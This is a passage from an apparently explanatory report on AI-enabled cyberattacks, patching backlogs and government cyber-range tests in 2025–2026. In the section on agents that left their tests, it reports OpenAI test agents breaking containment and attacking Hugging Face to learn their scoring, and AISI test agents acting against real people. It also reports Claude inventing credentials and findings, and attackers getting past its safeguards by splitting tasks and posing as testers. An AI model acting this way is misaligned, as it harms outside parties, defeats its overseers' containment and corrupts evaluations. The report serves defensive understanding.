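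How bad that second result is depends on whether the supply of flaws is finite. If it is endless, four times as many victims every month is a lasting loss. If the software contains a finite number of flaws and AI only finds them sooner, attackers exploit the same total in a quarter of the time, and defenders face a short, severe period followed by a quieter one. deSouza (2026) made a similar prediction for Google Cloud in April in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*.

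Patching capacity matters most when it is close to the arrival rate. In another of the paper's examples, 100 new flaws arrive per period. Attackers exploit about 84 if defenders can patch 10, about seven if they can patch 100, and 0.3 if they can patch 200. The last doubling helps even though it gives defenders twice the capacity they need on average, because flaws arrive in bursts and the spare capacity lets defenders patch them before attackers exploit them.

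In one model in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, the average time from entering the patching queue to receiving a patch is 1 / (capacity − arrivals). If a team can install 12 updates a month, an update waits an average of five days when six arrive each month, and a month when 11 arrive. If 12 or more arrive, the average wait grows without limit. An IT department that seemed to be keeping up in 2025 could therefore have fallen badly behind when the number of updates doubled, even if its staff worked as fast as before.

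Yun and colleagues compared their model with 4,410 flaws that a Google testing service found in 260 open-source projects between 2016 and 2024. The model closely reproduced the rise and fall in open flaws once they split the period into stretches with different patching capacity. Patch times had a heavy tail, meaning very long delays were much more common than an exponential curve would predict. If delays followed that curve and averaged 30 days, about one in 22,000 would last longer than 300 days. With a heavy tail, such delays are a normal part of the backlog, and a burst of new flaws can still affect it long afterwards.

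The paper also replays the same data with an algorithm that raises and lowers patching effort as the queue changes. The average number of open flaws fell by more than 90% on the same total budget. Real maintainers are volunteers who can't increase their effort on demand, so this reduction is best read as an upper limit on what better timing could achieve.

The model is a better guide to the direction of change than to its size. It assumes that all flaws are equally attractive to attackers, and in the first example attackers exploit about half of them, while real attackers use around one in a hundred or fewer. It also counts every discovery as a new danger, although a flaw that the software's maker finds and fixes first threatens only owners who are slow to update.

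### Will the flood level off?

Talos expects the surge in disclosed flaws to subside. According to Dontje, AI models are finding a backlog of flaws in old, widely used code, and disclosures should decline once software makers have fixed that backlog and check new code with AI before release. Hinton adds that the models find known types of flaw more efficiently but have not found a new type.

Talos's precedent is the format-string flaw, in which a function that prints text treats a user's input as instructions. Researchers recognised the type in 2000, and discoveries rose until 2005 and then fell. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because a format-string flaw is one simple mistake that automatic tools can spot in source code. The flaws of 2026 include memory errors, missing permission checks and faults in login systems, and memory errors were still common decades after programmers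 learned to recognise them. Newer models also kept finding flaws in Firefox.

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still oversees its kernel, said in November that he saw signs that the flood of AI-prompted patches had peaked, according to The Register. He is well placed to judge Linux, but it has experienced maintainers, and researchers turned AI on it early, so its patches could peak well before those for software that has received less attention. A few days later, Anthropic's deputy security chief, Jason Clinton, reportedly warned that the worst was still months away and would leave too little time to patch critical infrastructure. His company sells AI models, so he has a commercial reason to stress their power.

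The overall counts don't yet show a peak. CVE publication seems to have accelerated after September, and Anthropic's models added nearly 12,000 possible flaws to the company's list in the eight weeks before 2 November. Most of those had no CVE number yet, so much of the coming disclosure depends on how fast people can check what the models have already found.

Danger would also peak later than disclosures. Suppose makers publish 20,000 flaws in one month and 1,000 fewer in each month after that, while owners can patch 12,000 a month. The backlog still grows for eight months, to 36,000, because disclosures exceed that capacity. It then shrinks, and disappears only at the end of the seventeenth month. If owners could patch 16,000 a month, the backlog would peak at 10,000 and be gone by the end of the ninth month.

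## AI-run attacks on live targets

After finding a flaw and building an exploit, an intruder still has to move through the victim's network, collect passwords and choose what to steal. Until 2025, people did nearly all of that work. Four cases since then show how much of it AI can do and where people were still necessary.

### An espionage campaign run through Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

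The group had built a program that divided each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to many copies of Claude. Each job looked like routine work, and the operators claimed to be security staff testing a client's defences. Claude mapped the targets' networks, found weaknesses, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. The hacking tools were mostly standard open-source ones, so what was new was how the group coordinated them.

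People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as using an exploit or deciding which data to keep. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting the data from a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes on the task. An operator who gives ten minutes to each four-hour job could in principle supervise 24 of them at once.

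Claude also made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its claims. Human checking adds the same kind of extra work to AI searches for flaws.

The volume of activity eventually exposed the group. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned the group's accounts, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It then improved the software that screens Claude's use for cyberattacks and began building systems to detect attacks earlier. These changes made Claude harder to misuse but did not secure the victims' networks. Anthropic found signs that the group had already passed its access to those networks to other teams, and banning accounts doesn't remove intruders who have another way in.

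The group could also switch to an open-weight model, whose use no company monitors. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) mentions reports that by mid-August suspected Chinese groups had used autonomous tools against several government organisations in one Asian country. Booz Allen sells cyber services to governments, so it benefits from alarm about such attacks.

### A zero-day that criminals built with AI

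In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed attackers had developed with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source, web-based tool for managing computers. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), several criminal groups planned to use it against many victims at once.

Google had high confidence that a model other than its own Gemini had helped find the flaw and write the exploit. The script was full of textbook-style explanatory comments and contained a severity score that the model had invented. People planned the campaign, and they needed a valid password for each victim to use the exploit.

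Google may have prevented the attack by telling the tool's maker about the flaw, and the maker released a patch. Luck may also have helped, since SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals' own errors probably interfered with the exploit.

The patch fixed one mistake in one product, an exception the programmer had written that trusted something it shouldn't have. This was a logic error, so a memory-safe language would not have prevented it, and fuzzers tend to miss such errors because nothing crashes. A language model can detect that the exception contradicts the purpose of the surrounding code, and the maker could have run the same check before the criminals did.

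Google recognised this exploit as AI-made partly because its developers carelessly left in the comments and the invented score. Deleting them would remove most of that evidence. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, told SiliconANGLE that there are probably many more such zero-days than the ones Google can trace to AI. His team sells expertise on threats, but the reasoning holds regardless.

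State groups were using models for less original work. APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them, which fits the growth in attacks on such flaws (n-days). A suspected Chinese group ran AI agents against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian security firm with little human oversight.

Some malware uses an AI model while the attack is running. PROMPTSPY, a spyware program for Android, sends Gemini a description of the victim's screen, and Gemini replies with where to tap. The owner of a commercial model can interfere with such attacks, and Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind PROMPTSPY. However, its operators can remotely give it a new access key, so a ban may only delay them.

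### AI agents that left their tests

In the third case, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, with no criminal or spy behind the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the outside evaluation group METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had shared information on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

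OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and believed the environment was sealed. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, an academic review of AI and national cyber defence, reject the popular description of models "going rogue". They attribute the failure to the isolation and argue that any organisation can improve how it contains its agents without owning an advanced model.

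Isolation also failed at AISI, whose staff run such tests professionally. AISI disclosed in its *Incident Report* that agents in a routine test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The test's design allowed this by giving the agents open internet access and turning some safety filters off. AISI's security team caught the activity on 28 July, when it noticed unusual data leaving the institute's research systems.

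### The AI tool inside Binance

Hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, on 29 October 2026, and AI on Binance's side helped them. The FBI blamed North Korea. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, summarises Binance's own account of the theft.

The hackers spent months preparing. In June an engineer who worked on Binance's cryptocurrency wallets clicked on a malicious search advert and installed a fake version of a common programming tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the passwords, but the hackers had already learned who did what in the team. In September they used a job site to approach a second engineer, gave him two fake interviews and got him to download a work sample containing malware. Binance called the malware "zero-day", meaning that its security software had not encountered it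 before.

On 20 October the hackers used the second engineer's computer to reach an internal AI tool, and through the tool they took over two colleagues' computers. One colleague was the engineer from June, whose new computer held a credential for installing software on Binance's systems. Nine days later the hackers used that credential to take funds from several of the exchange's online wallets in four minutes.

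People did the slow parts of this attack, running the interviews and working out whom to target. Nothing in Binance's account shows that the hackers used their own AI to plan the theft. In the Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal says the attack was new because the victim had AI, adding, "The new thing here is not that the attacker had AI."

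Binance said it had detected and stopped 57 other suspected North Korean attacks in 2026. But its June response dealt with one infected computer, the hackers still had their knowledge of the staff, and the security software missed the new malware. Binance has since rebuilt the wallet system, the AI tool and the rules on who can use it. It also replaced affected devices, cancelled engineers' credentials and tightened the checks on wallet payments.

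The company has an interest in portraying the attack as unusually sophisticated. Tyler Reguly of the security firm Fortra pointed to what employees can download and run on work laptops, a more ordinary weakness. He conceded that developers' laptops are among the hardest to lock down without hindering their work.

### How often attackers use AI

These cases attracted attention because they were unusual. *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI appeared in only 8% of the incidents Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter of 2026.

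Even if none of those incidents would have happened without AI, AI added only about 9% to the total (8 incidents for every 92 others). Flashpoint's count of ransomware victims rose by 45% in a year, and AI would have to be behind 31% of incidents to explain a rise that large on its own. Most of the recent growth in attacks therefore probably has other causes, unless investigators miss most uses of AI.

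Rapid7's investigators must miss some uses of AI, because they see what an intruder did on the victim's computers but seldom what the intruder asked a model beforehand. Anthropic could describe the 2025 campaign because it had Claude's records. If Rapid7 recognised one use in three, the real share would be 24%. The 8% figure also counts an incident in which a model polished a phishing email the same as one in which agents did most of the work. It is therefore better evidence that AI-run attacks were still uncommon than of AI's total contribution.

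### Simulated networks

Tests show what the models could do if an attacker used them fully. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking practice. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes the first two, a company network that takes 32 steps to defeat and an industrial control system that takes seven. Seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 got further as AISI allowed them more computing, with no sign of a limit.

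In the two ranges, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, the agents began inside a network that nobody was defending. AISI noted that the ranges also had no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy, whose results came out on 1 December 2026, is much better protected. The table combines figures from AISI, Woodward and Rogoyski, and Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

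| Range | Reported | Model | Successful runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | July 2026 | Kimi K3 (open weights) | 1 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Mythos Preview (newer version) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | every completed run |
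| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Progress on the easier range was fast. In March the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that no public model had completed a simulated company attack, though the best got more than halfway at a cost of about £65 an attempt. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first to finish The Last Ones, in April. Kimi K3 had also finished it by July. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the network would take a human expert about 20 hours, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

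Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive research. Its designers planted no route to the target. They separated the office, management and research systems, required administrators to use a dedicated computer, protected the internal traffic and installed software that blocks suspicious programs. Given a network connection but no password, the agents had to gain control of the research systems.

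*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The five hours in Constantin's headline is therefore well below the length of a typical run. The agents formed theories about how the defences worked, designed experiments to test them and wrote their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, so its true success rate on this network is very likely above 75%.

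The result counts against Woodward and Rogoyski's August claim that AI exploits familiar weaknesses but doesn't yet create access where basic security is sound. It doesn't cleanly refute the claim, because an accidentally misconfigured router let the agents reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The machines also had no patches from September or later, and AISI had to switch off a Windows feature that protects passwords. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. However, real companies have misconfigured routers and missing patches too, usually more of them.

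The largest omission from the ranges is a security team. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers, but nobody, human or AI, to notice the attack and respond. The ranges therefore cover undefended and passively defended networks, and an attack on a company with analysts on duty overnight could turn out very differently. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a separate set of tests from June, gives some idea of the difference. Its models could alter their malware to get past a computer's defences, but they missed parts of the network, varied a lot between runs and left warning signs when the defences responded. Those results predate the Astra models.

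### Which side automation favours

Attackers can succeed even when most of their attempts fail. Of the 58 suspected North Korean attacks on Binance that the company has disclosed for 2026, 57 failed, yet the hackers still gained an average of more than $100 million per attempt. The group behind the 2025 campaign also succeeded, although it broke into only a handful of its 30 targets. A defender's mistakes do more harm. If an automated system checks 100,000 actions a day on a hospital's network and wrongly blocks one in 10,000, it blocks ten legitimate actions every day, and one of them may be a doctor opening a patient's file. The hospital will probably let the system raise alarms but not block anything, and somebody has to read the alarms.

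People who expect defenders to gain point out that defenders control the systems under attack. A software maker has the source code and can fix flaws before release, and a network's owner has the logs and can change the layout at any time. Anthropic argued in 2025 that the abilities that make a model useful to hackers also make it essential for defence. Its investigators used Claude to analyse the evidence from the campaign. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells the model to both groups of potential users, but the argument is still plausible.

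An intruder must get through many steps and can be detected at any of them. The table assumes that an attack has 32 steps, as in The Last Ones, that each step has the same chance of raising an alarm that someone acts on in time, and that every attempt costs $168.

| Chance of a useful alarm at each step | Attempts that succeed | Cost per success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 100% | $168 |
| 5% | 19% | about $870 |
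| 10% | 3.4% | about $4,900 |

Doubling the chance of an alarm from 5% to 10% makes each success cost more than five times as much. The real cost would be somewhat lower, since failed attempts end early. AI agents also seem easy to notice so far. The NCSC described their attacks in March as noisy, and the volume of requests exposed the 2025 campaign.

The results in that table depend mostly on the condition "acts on in time." GPT-6.2 Astra's median run would fit between the end of one working day and the start of the next. In Mandiant's data for 2025, the median intruder went unnoticed for 14 days, long enough for about 20 consecutive runs of that length. Answering alarms around the clock gives a company a real advantage over a noisy attacker, but that advantage almost disappears if weekend alarms wait until Monday.

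Adding AI to the defence can also give the attacker something to hijack. A tool that watches every computer needs access to every computer. The hackers at Binance used an internal AI tool to spread from one engineer to two more. Defenders therefore have to limit what each tool can reach, even though this makes it worse at detecting attacks.

Defenders also can't be sure of keeping access to the best models. In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to obtain licences before offering its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The academics Woodward and Rogoyski report that the company couldn't quickly tell foreign customers from domestic ones, so it disabled the models for everyone, and businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. An attacker running an open-weight model on their own machines doesn't face that risk. Woodward and Rogoyski cite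 analysts who think the advantage may shift to attackers until defenders deploy AI on a similar scale, but the two academics consider the overall picture more mixed than headlines suggest.

The evidence from 2026 broadly fits the analysts' prediction. AI appears to have cut the cost of an attempt faster than owners have automated their response, although the tests that suggest this had nobody responding to the attacks. Defenders have an advantage in code and logs, but they need staff to use it. When AISI had a range of models look for mistakes in its own cloud systems, it found and fixed several real problems, but the work took its engineering, security and cyber teams two weeks, and few companies have teams like those. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a similar trial in the UK government.

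### Organisations that update slowly

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) is about what it calls trailing-edge organisations, which rely on old software, employ too few security staff and take a long time to install patches. It argues that much of the debate about AI and cyber defence assumes that organisations can use the new tools, for instance to prove mathematically that their software has no flaws. That may be realistic for a few well-equipped companies, but it is irrelevant to most others.

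Neglecting security could once have been reasonable for a firm with little worth stealing, because attackers left it alone. The paper predicts that AI will end this by making attacks cheaper and leaving the firm less time to patch. Matching today's best defenders will then not be enough, because even they will need to be faster.

Whether cheaper attacks reach a small firm depends on a simple condition. An attack is worth trying if

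chance of success × gain > cost of the attempt

If a successful attack on a small firm would yield $5,000, an expert who charges $100 an hour and needs 20 hours spends $2,000, so the attack is profitable only if it succeeds more than 40% of the time. An AI attack at $168 an attempt needs a success rate of only about 3.4%. The saving hardly matters for a target like Binance, because the hackers would have been willing to spend millions. Cheap AI attacks therefore make the most difference to small firms, which already fare worse than large ones in the loss records.

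The $168 covers only computing. A criminal also has to find the victim, turn access into money and avoid arrest, all of which take time that a model may not save. If these tasks cost $1,000 per attempt, the attacker needs a success rate of 23%, and many small firms become unattractive again. No public record gives that cost for an AI-run attack, so nobody can yet say how small a firm criminals will find worth attacking.

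Slow organisations can also defend themselves without running AI, by paying a provider to watch their network or moving to cloud services whose owners install the patches. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* summarises the NCSC's advice as exposing less to the internet and patching within hours. Firms that typically take months to patch can't realistically do it within hours, but they can disconnect a forgotten VPN gateway so that they no longer have to patch it in time.
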